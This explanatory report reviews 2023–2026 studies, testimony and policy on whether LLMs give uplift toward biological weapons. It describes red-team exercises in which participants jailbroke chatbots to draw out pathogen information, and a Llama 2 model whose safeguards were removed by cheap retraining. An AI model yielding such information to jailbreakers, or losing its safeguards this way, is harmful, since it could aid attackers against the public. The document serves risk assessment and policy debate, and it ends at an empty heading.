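# AI and biological weapons risk in 2023: the studies, the Senate testimony and the policy response

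## Why chatbots were linked to biological weapons, and the MIT classroom exercise of June 2023

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin that someone spreads on purpose to harm people, animals or crops. Several states developed such weapons in the twentieth century, and a few terrorist groups have tried to. In 2023 researchers, AI companies and governments began to ask whether a new technology, the large language model (LLM), could make developing them easier. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs.

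Biological attacks have been rare, and most have done little damage. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 article, cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. The only fatal one was the mailing of anthrax letters in the United States in 2001, which killed five people. Part of the reason is that pathogens make poor weapons. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports from interviews with people who have worked in laboratories for decades that nobody can aim a virus or time its spread, and that a bomb or a gun works better for almost any practical goal.

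The other part is difficulty. An attacker needs materials, equipment and knowledge, including tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon and still took five years to produce it. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute that had designed the weapon came to work beside them. Fear of detection makes the work harder, since the prospect of an inspection or a police visit can lead a covert programme to stop work and move its equipment.

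A chatbot's effect on the risk therefore depends on which of these barriers it lowers, and for whom. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Jonas Sandbrink (2023) distinguished LLMs from biological design tools, and much of the later debate adopted this distinction. He argued that LLMs may make more people capable of an attack, because they explain specialist knowledge at the user's own level and may come to help with failed experiments. Biological design tools are AI systems trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, that help specialists design molecules or organisms. They do little for beginners but may increase the worst harm that an expert could do in an attack. Sandbrink called these risks "still largely speculative" and left open how much of a barrier tacit knowledge would remain. The two categories have since begun to merge. In *Coding Agents Are Changing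 the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn that AI agents able to write software could help people modify or build harmful biological tools.

Sandbrink thought the most effective protection might be at the point where a digital design becomes a physical object. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it. In DNA synthesis screening, the company checks the order and the customer's identity before shipping. In 2023 the leading firms did this voluntarily, but others did not.

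The dispute throughout is over uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than with the resources they would have had anyway. In 2023 those resources already included search engines, textbooks and published papers. To measure uplift, an experimenter gives two groups the same task, time limit and scoring. One group has the internet and an LLM, the other has only the internet, and uplift is the difference between their average scores. An experiment without the internet-only group has no baseline and cannot measure uplift.

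OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had already made a rough comparison of this kind before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It used red-teaming, in which people play the adversary to find out what harm a system could do or permit, and covered nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the testers put a set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and finished their research sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours and without loss of accuracy. They also found that its answers were often too vague to use and that longer answers were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was "an insufficient condition for proliferation", since an attacker would still need restricted materials and laboratory equipment. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the times, and the comparison did not show whether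 a novice would have ended up with a workable plan.

### The exercise

The study that brought the worry to a wider public came out of "Safeguarding the Future", a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, conceived the study. He was also affiliated with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the SecureDNA Foundation, which develops DNA screening. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 6 June 2023 and described what happened in a single hour of class.

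Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. The participants had already heard experts discuss biological risk, so they knew roughly what to worry about. Each group had one computer with access to GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and some open models. For sixty minutes, the groups tried to get the chatbots to walk them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. Each group then reported what it had learned and how much careful wording this had taken, and the paper is based on those reports.

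In that hour the chatbots named four viruses that specialists consider among the most serious pandemic threats. They outlined how laboratories produce such viruses, pointed to published technical instructions, and described weaknesses in the controls on commercial DNA. They also made suggestions for people who lacked the skill to do the work themselves. Soice and her co-authors judged that an expert would have picked largely the same material, though the chatbots missed a technical requirement that makes one of the four viruses even harder to obtain.

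The chatbots answered most questions, occasionally adding a reminder not to misuse the information. Two groups met some refusals and got past them with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests so that a model gives answers its developers trained it to refuse. The third group met no refusals. Before the class ended, a few beginners had obtained dangerous information from some chatbots that companies had trained to withhold it. This is the paper's firmest result because it needs no comparison group.

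Soice and colleagues made three proposals:

- Outside specialists in catastrophic biological risk should evaluate any new LLM larger than GPT-3 before the public gets access to it.
- Developers should remove the most hazardous publications from their training data. A preliminary assessment put these at under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature.
- All DNA providers should screen their orders, and laboratories that do work for hire should check the DNA that customers send them.

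The second proposal assumes that a model cannot reveal information left out of its training data. The paper acknowledged that curated models would be less useful for research in the affected fields, but argued that the loss was worth accepting. Curation would be less effective for a chatbot that can search the web, as Bing already could. A large part of the third proposal's appeal is that it does not depend on how any AI system behaves. It was also the measure Sandbrink favoured.

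### What the exercise could and could not show

The abstract says that LLMs will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible "as soon as they are ...", even to people with little or no laboratory experience. The paper later concedes that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert to causing a pandemic, and certainly not in an hour. It adds that none of the four viruses was an especially likely source of a deliberate pandemic. One would certainly cause a pandemic if someone released it, but non-scientists have no way to produce it. The other three were less of a threat because of existing immunity or doubtful transmission between people. The paper attributes the shortfall mainly to the limits of public knowledge about dangerous agents, and much less to any weakness of the chatbots. The abstract's claim is therefore a forecast of what would happen if scientists identified a worse pathogen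 and published their findings.

The methods section describes the work as "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". Researchers who pre-register a study publicly commit to their questions and analysis before they collect data, so that they cannot pick out the striking results afterwards. The class did not do this, and it kept no detailed records of prompts and answers. Esvelt and his co-authors published anyway because they found the results worrying enough to justify a warning.

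Those are ordinary limits for a pilot. The missing internet-only group is more serious, because the claim people took from the paper was about uplift. A fourth group with an hour, a search engine and no chatbot might have found almost everything, which would mean uplift was close to zero, or it might have struggled with the technical literature, which would mean uplift was large. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is unclear how much the chatbots contributed even within the three groups. Nobody attempted laboratory work, so the exercise provides no evidence about tacit knowledge.

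Others who cited the finding left out most of these qualifications. Ten days later, Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) reported that AI and advances in genetic engineering had "dramatically reduced the skills, money and time needed to engineer a catastrophe", and presented the MIT exercise as the news behind the story. It described the participants as undergraduates, a detail that is not in the paper. An overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, cited the exercise for the claim that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens, but the students had run out of time before they could ask a chatbot to take them through a protocol.

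### Open-weight models and the missing baseline

Better safeguards would address much of what the class had found, provided that users cannot remove them. But anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, retrain it cheaply and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Esvelt's group studied this problem in October 2023. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released that summer. One was Meta's own version with its safeguards. Outside developers had retrained the other to answer everything, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers.

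Seventeen people took part, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The researchers asked them to find out how to obtain a virus that had caused a historical pandemic. They chose this virus because most people today have some immunity to its descendants, which makes it less dangerous to study. Participants had to pretend openly that they wanted to kill people. This instruction was central to the design because the researchers wanted to simulate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and even the imperfect safeguards of 2023 would catch a request from a self-declared terrorist. Eleven of the seventeen followed this instruction closely. The researchers had privately worked out several possible routes to the virus and listed the key information each required, and they checked the chat logs against this list.

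Meta's version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant collected all the information for any route within the one to three hours available, although one came very close. Participants lost a lot of time to false facts and invented references. The researchers could get all the information for a route from the altered model in under an hour, but they already knew the answers and could ignore its mistakes. Their test showed that the model contained the information, but not whether a novice could extract it.

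Gopal and colleagues argued that the policy problem came from the difference in cost between training Llama 2, which they estimated at around $5 million in computing, and the retraining that removed its safeguards, which had cost about $200. They proposed that developers who release a model's weights, or fail to keep them secure, should be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set threshold, whoever causes it, and should have to insure against it. They did not propose a ban on releasing weights. They based the proposal on the law on nuclear power plants, and premiums would rise with a model's biological capability.

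The study compared a guarded model with an unguarded one, which shows how much the safeguards were holding back but not how much uplift either model gives over a search engine. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) made this objection at length in *Propaganda or Science*, against both MIT studies and the policy papers that relied on them. The essay sets two tests for anyone who would restrict open models on these grounds. LLMs must provide something that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and lacking it must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. If materials and laboratory work account for nearly all the difficulty, even a perfect tutor removes very little of it. On the first test, 1a3orn reported that a handful of searches turned up most of the alarming information from the June exercise. This is weak evidence, since a reader of the paper already knows what to search for.

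Gopal and her co-authors had anticipated the point. They wrote that they were not claiming LLMs provide information "that is otherwise unattainable". They argued that people use chatbots for things they could have looked up because chatbots simplify the material and gather it in one place, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". 1a3orn replied by rewriting the passage with "Google search" in place of LLMs, and observed that it read just as well and would persuade nobody to outlaw search engines. The parody works against the argument as written. It is less effective against a version that one of the study's authors gave in reply to the essay. That version compared a capable LLM to a cheap expert who can answer follow-up questions about an experiment, which a list of search results does not do.

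In the same reply, the author conceded that a search-engine control would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one and decided against it. The author also accepted that without one, the paper did not support the conclusion that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by the forecast about future, more capable models. Jeff Kaufman (2023), a colleague at SecureBio, wrote in a personal post, *Public Weights?*, that he liked much of the paper but did not think it had a settled message. That seems right, because the experiment concerned one model in 2023, while the conclusion and the policy proposal concerned its successors.

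*Propaganda or Science* also charges that the research served advocacy. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, had supported most of the organisations involved, and 1a3orn argued that experiments without a control group could never have come out in favour of open models. The criticism of the design is sound, but the inference about motive is weaker, because Open Philanthropy also funded the doctoral research of Sandbrink, who in his paper called for studies "carefully designed to evaluate how much uplift" AI gives over the internet.

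Later evidence has supported the authors on the narrow question of speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that general-purpose AI lets novices find and understand relevant information faster than internet searches alone. The essay's second test is whether speed at that stage matters much, and specialists disagree widely about it. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse the genome of a virus. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone, and the other estimated 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how hard the practical work is and whether anyone would notice it. If the lower estimate is right, nearly everyone who already has the information lacks the hands-on skill or unsupervised laboratory access to use it.

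### A later review of the evidence

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published research on LLMs and biological design tools. They found it young, "often speculative in nature", or limited by immature methods that were thinly reported. They wrote that the June 2023 exercise lacked "a critical baseline". By then, RAND's red-team study and the other tests that did include an internet-only group had reported either no statistically significant uplift or an uplift that the developer called minor. The reviewers concluded that the LLMs then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack.

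That verdict goes somewhat further than the evidence supports. A study that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one, and the models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, while current systems are far more capable. The question about funding also applies to the reviewers, several of whom worked at Cohere and Mistral, which release model weights themselves.

In their review, Peppin and his co-authors describe a chain that runs from a harmful intention through an idea and a genetic sequence to a live organism, which the attacker must then grow, test and spread. Nearly all the experiments with LLMs had looked at the first stages. The reviewers knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information with success at any later stage, and they urged researchers to examine the whole chain. They kept this judgement in the final version of June 2025, along with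 a warning that it would be "irresponsible" to read their findings as a dismissal of the risk.

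## Anthropic's tests and Dario Amodei's Senate testimony of 25 July 2023

Seven weeks after the MIT paper appeared, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a similar warning to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Amodei, whose company develops the chatbot Claude, told the senators that within two to three years AI might supply the knowledge that most would-be attackers lack. His evidence came from tests that were much longer than the hour-long class at MIT and involved biosecurity specialists instead of beginners.

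### The tests

Anthropic published a short account of the tests, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the day after the hearing. According to the account, biosecurity experts worked with the company for more than 150 hours over six months, trying to get harmful biological information from its model. They used a private interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that covered the public versions, and they learned to jailbreak the model. The project began by defining what information would be dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. A single alarming answer is little evidence of danger, because an attack requires many correct pieces of information.

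The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. This was infrequent in most areas but frequent in some. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and do some tasks they otherwise could not. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It also found that filters on the model's output and simple changes in training made harmful answers less common, and it had added both to its public model.

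*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) described the method more fully in December. Anthropic had approached Gryphon, a biosecurity firm, to red-team its models. Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about the gaps in knowledge that keep a person from obtaining a biological weapon, covering every stage of the work. Because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, they asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they got almost every question right some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

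A beginner may not know which of the ten answers is right. Suppose a plan needs twenty separate facts and the user accepts the first answer to each. If the model is right 90% of the time, all twenty will be right in about 12% of attempts. At 99%, that rises to about 82%. These figures are only an illustration, since real errors are not independent and users can check some answers, but they show why a modest gain in reliability could matter a great deal.

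Gryphon ran a second test to look for such a gain. It worked with the developers to test versions that simulated the models of several months or a year before, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande wrote that a year earlier his team would probably have judged the risk low, and that a year later models "that could truly aid misuse might already be available". The test is good evidence that the models had improved at answering these questions, but it could not show how long the improvement would continue.

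### The testimony, written and spoken

In his prepared text, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them to arrive. Bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already present, while autonomous systems that people cannot control were a more distant danger. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the period in between, two to three years away, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to use it to cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology.

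Amodei said that one barrier to making a biological weapon is that some steps require knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks" and that few people have. Anthropic had found that the models of the time could supply part of this knowledge, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a "substantial risk" that models would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" in two to three years "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

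The extrapolation relied on the growth of three inputs. Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was rising two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that the efficiency of algorithms doubled yearly. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 times over two years at the low end and 8,000 times over three years at the high end. That is a very wide range for what he called a "straightforward extrapolation". The figures also measure only what goes into a model, and Amodei offered no way to convert them into correct answers about biology, let alone an attacker's chances of success.

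The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Amodei's forecast was stronger aloud than in writing. His opening statement repeated the extrapolation almost word for word but dropped the condition about safeguards. It also spoke of "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", where his written testimony had said AI could widen the range of people with the "technical capability" for a large attack. Later in the hearing he said the risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", and near the end he urged the senators to aim for "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". By then he had restored the condition, warning of "a really bad time" if nothing restrained what people could do with AI.

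Amodei was probably speaking loosely, not changing his mind, as the committee had the written version in front of it. The Reuters report, Bartz's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, also left out a qualification. It quoted Amodei as saying that AI tools could fill in some of the steps, but ended the quotation before the words "incompletely and unreliably". It did report his point that AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon.

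Amodei made three recommendations:

- The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers, which thieves could copy.
- New models should have to pass safety tests during training and before release, with national security risks first in line. He wanted a law that went beyond the voluntary commitments that seven companies had made at the White House four days earlier.
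- The government should fund research on measurement, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a proposed national computing resource for researchers, because nobody yet knew how to find everything a model could do without releasing it widely.

The second proposal depends on the third. As Amodei told the subcommittee, rules without reliable measurement would be "a rubber stamp".

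### The reactions in the room

Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, wanted an agency that could license high-risk AI development, and he called the White House commitments unspecific and unenforceable. He took the biological warning seriously but changed it, speaking in his second round of questions of an AI that might develop a pandemic virus "on its own". Amodei had warned about people misusing a model, and had placed autonomous systems in a later period.

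Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, was more interested in who controlled the technology. He asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, and Amodei agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10% were broadly correct. Hawley then asked about chips made in Taiwan and the pay of contractors in Kenya. Amy Klobuchar asked about elections and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. Reuters reported alarm among senators of both parties, but biology took up a small part of the two-hour hearing.

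The other two witnesses were computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, cited the MIT exercise in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) as a case of non-experts coaxing GPT-4 into advice on designing pandemic pathogens. At the hearing he asked governments to stop companies releasing more large models for anyone to download. He also asked them to fund defensive research in non-profit laboratories, because criminals would ignore the rules. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed compulsory recalls, under which the developer of a system that helped terrorists build biological weapons would have to withdraw it until it could show that this would not happen again. According to the hearing record, neither challenged the two-to-three-year forecast, and the panel included no specialist in biological weapons who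 might have questioned it.

Amodei was more moderate than Bengio on open-weight models. He thought the ones released by then carried limited risk, but he worried about where they were heading, because a developer cannot monitor what people do with weights it has released.

### Weak points in the argument

Gryphon's questions measured knowledge, but an attack requires more than knowledge. Casagrande said his own red-teaming could not establish whether the knowledge was enough, or whether an LLM was a better source of it than a search engine or a library. Detailed protocols had not been enough for the Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan. If models had supplied every missing fact by 2026, Amodei's written forecast would have come true, but whether many more people could carry out attacks, as he claimed in his spoken testimony, would still have depended on materials, equipment and practical skill.

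The claim that the knowledge was not on Google is also odd. Companies train LLMs largely on public text, so what a model knows has usually been published somewhere, at least in parts. Most likely, the knowledge was scattered, or only a specialist would know to look for it. A model that gathers such material is useful, but this is a weaker claim than the one the senators heard. Anthropic had also not yet compared the model with a search engine, and its post the day after the testimony listed that comparison among the experiments it still wanted to run. In December, after a first small trial with RAND, Casagrande wrote that nobody had yet made a large enough comparison.

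Outsiders could not settle the matter because Anthropic did not publish the questions, the answers or the scores. It had a good reason to withhold the questions and answers, but a table showing only how often older and newer models were right would have helped sceptics a lot without giving attackers much. Amodei offered senators a private briefing and said the officials who had already received one found the results "disquieting", but the public could not see the data behind that reaction.

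A company also has something to gain from such a warning. The warning advertises the power of its product, and compulsory tests would be easiest for firms that already employ people to run them. Limits on open models would hold back free competitors. However, Amodei also told the Senate that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome", an unusual position for a chief executive. The commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from outside the company, though it does not make the forecast wrong. Amodei himself asked for tests by third parties and the government.

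He also anticipated the question of why he was building the technology at all. He wrote that its benefits would be profound if society could control the risks, that an American withdrawal would hand the technology to adversaries, and that work on the most powerful models often produces the best protections. The third reason has some support here, since the project that found the harmful answers also produced ways to reduce them. But the second and third reasons would justify continuing to build the most powerful models however dangerous they became.

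### The forecast after three years

The period two to three years after the hearing ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Two months before it began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a grade in the company's safety policy. Its safeguards combine defences against theft of the model's weights with classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related content.

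The policy requires the higher level of protection when a model reaches a set capability, and also when the company cannot show that the model is far enough below it, so the decision did not by itself confirm the forecast. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025), the company explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. Within a year, Claude's score on a test of solving problems in virology experiments had risen from below the level of leading experts to well above it. In the company's trials, people using Claude had also written much better plans than people using only the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that writing a plan is an imperfect stand-in for carrying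 it out, and still classed AI-assisted biological attacks as a low-probability danger.

By 2026 the company was using a grade called CB-1, which is close to what Amodei had forecast. It covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind. In June 2026, within the forecast period, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but was much less sure of this than it had been with earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", a different group from the newcomers Amodei had warned about.

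The September report on its successor, Mythos 5.1, shows how easily a precaution turns into a finding. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The detailed section says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that Anthropic had "conservatively treated" the earlier models as if they did. The more cautious wording fits the test results better:

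| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.22 |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87; the company's mark for notable ability is 0.80 |
| Uplift as rated by biology experts, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2: saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields |

The trend Amodei described in models' knowledge continued, but their reliability lagged behind. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, figures that turned out to be guesses, and early plans that were too optimistic. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. In 2023 Casagrande had expected the next year's models to make too few mistakes for this to be an obstacle. The ability to spot a wrong answer is one of the pieces a beginner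 is missing, and these tests do not show that the model supplies it. Amodei's written forecast therefore looks right about the direction and roughly right about when a developer would have to take the risk seriously, but nobody has publicly demonstrated that a model fills in all the missing pieces.

The absence of a catastrophe does not refute Amodei's written forecast either, because the forecast concerned a world without safeguards and Anthropic had put safeguards in place. With them, the company rated the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible". *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, which was most of the forecast period. The safeguards also interfered with legitimate work. In August 2026 the company cut the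 biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

Most of this evidence still comes from Anthropic, which sells the models and also sets the thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revision to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The trust that oversees the company could have asked for an outside review of that report but did not, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

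The first public sign of possible misuse came in September 2026, when Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that no company had published evidence of this kind before. The blocked scientists already had much of the training that Amodei feared AI would make unnecessary.

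## RAND's red-team study, and the controlled tests that followed

The MIT class had no internet-only group, and in July 2023 Anthropic had not yet run its planned comparison with search engines. RAND, an American non-profit that does policy research for governments, ran such a comparison later that summer. It published the work in two parts, which left very different impressions.

RAND published its interim report on 16 October 2023, two weeks before the US executive order on AI, which RAND had helped draft. The report gave examples of chatbot answers that had worried the researchers, but no scores. RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), a newsletter item on the report, described "concerning outputs" that could help someone plan an attack, but added that nobody yet knew whether they went beyond the harmful information already online. The answers made alarming headlines.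 RAND published its comparison of teams with and without a chatbot on 25 January 2024, and the teams with one had done no better.

### Twelve teams and two unnamed chatbots

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, describes twelve main teams of three people. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack on paper. Each played the attackers in one of four scenarios: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, or a private military company. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had one of two LLMs. The researchers assigned access at random. They called the models LLM A and LLM B so that nobody would draw conclusions about particular products. A typical team had a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew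 LLMs, and all the teams received guidance on jailbreaks.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans on a scale from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless). After a first round, they met for two days, heard the experts who had given each plan its lowest and highest scores explain their reasoning, and then gave their final scores.

Each plan received one score for biological feasibility and one for operational feasibility, which covers the non-scientific side of an attack. The researchers combined the two into a viability score by taking the geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scores 2 for biology and 8 for operations gets √(2 × 8) = 4, while a plan that scores 5 on both gets 5, although both plans have an ordinary average of 5. The formula gives lower scores to lopsided plans because an attack fails if either half fails.

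| Average score | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B | Both LLMs | p-value, both LLMs against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 0.37 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 | 0.41 |

The teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower for viability than the teams without one. The p-value of 0.64 means that if the LLMs had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when that figure is below 5%. No team, with or without an LLM, wrote a plan that the judges considered workable.

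The chat logs and interviews suggest why the models helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and one team "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. One LLM B team said it had been getting the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the twelve.

### The three extra teams

Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience and access to an LLM, but knew little about biology or LLMs. Their plans ranked last and third from last among the fifteen. This weakly suggests that a chatbot could not make up for missing expertise, but the study had no matching team of beginners with only the internet, so it could not measure uplift for them. It therefore provides little evidence about beginners, who were the focus of the MIT exercise and Amodei's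 testimony.

The researchers recruited the third team after noticing that other teams were struggling to get useful answers. Its members were skilled at jailbreaking but had no background in biology or operations, and their plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. After studying the logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues attributed the plan's biological score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature. The team had not relied on the LLM for its central tactics either, so the high score is weak evidence that jailbreaking gave it valuable information.

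The score is also doubtful. The team started and finished late, so only four experts judged its plan. They skipped the two-day discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would put this team below the best of the twelve main teams, which scored 5.11.

### What the null result can bear

Mouton and colleagues estimated that twelve plans were only enough to detect a difference of about one point, and that confirming a difference as small as 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. (Their statistics suggest about sixteen times.) The same statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with an LLM to 0.8 points better. The study therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely, but a gain of half a point would fit the data. With only four internet-only teams, one unusual team could also noticeably affect the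 result, and one of the four spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario.

Mouton and his co-authors tested only models with their safeguards on, not a model without them, such as the altered version of Llama 2 that Gopal's group studied that autumn. No one attempted laboratory work. The authors concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the LLMs of summer 2023, but they also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The second statement is easier to defend because, as they acknowledged, the players' inexperience or the design of the exercise could have produced the same result whatever the models could do.

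An earlier account of the study had sounded more worrying. Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific worked on it with RAND, told a Senate forum on 6 December 2023 that teams with an LLM planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better", while the scientific side showed no significant difference. The final report, seven weeks later, found no statistically significant difference in operational scores either, with p = 0.41 for both models together and p = 0.14 for LLM A alone, the better of the two. Casagrande gave no figures, so he may have been working from earlier scores or using "significantly" in its everyday sense. He did call the finding preliminary because there were so few teams. Teams with an LLM scored higher in only one of four comparisons (two models, two kinds of feasibility), the operational score for LLM A, and one in four is unremarkable.

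In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Matthew Walsh (2024) thought RAND had overstated its case by drawing conclusions about the risk of an attack from an exercise in planning one. He objected that RAND had not named the models, so nobody could repeat the test or learn which features of a chatbot mattered. He also pointed out that two plans can get the same low score for different reasons, and that knowing why plans fail would help people design defences. Discussing the jailbreaking team, he agreed with RAND that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

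### OpenAI's experiment and its statistical correction

Six days after RAND's final report, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which describes an experiment with individuals instead of teams. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. In sessions of up to five hours, they answered five research questions written by Gryphon, one for each stage of making a weapon. Each question concerned a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers.

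GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. It did not save either group time, though it had in OpenAI's rough comparison a year earlier. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their expertise or from the missing safeguards. OpenAI listed the unguarded model as one possible reason its result differed from RAND's, along with the larger sample, shorter tasks and different scoring.

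OpenAI described the effect as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. OpenAI had tested five measures across several tasks and two groups of people, and when researchers run many tests, a few will look significant by luck. The correction guards against this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so with ten tests a p-value has to be below 0.005. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, with no correction.

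The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought this correction was the wrong way to treat the data. On one of the five tasks, he noted, experts with GPT-4 could be read as four times as likely to succeed as those without it. He wanted a larger trial with experts and a single preregistered, uncorrected test, which would settle the statistical dispute. Dropping the correction after seeing the results would have been unreliable, because researchers who choose their main measure at that point can nearly always find one that is statistically significant.

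OpenAI raised a better objection to its own method, that standard statistical tests strictly limit false alarms, while in a study meant to give early warning of a danger, a missed signal may do far more harm. Even a statistically significant result would not show whether a difference of 0.88 points matters. Walsh also noted that the scale gave participants who missed an early step no credit for correct later ones, so someone with one gap could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing.

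### Larger trials on paper and on screen

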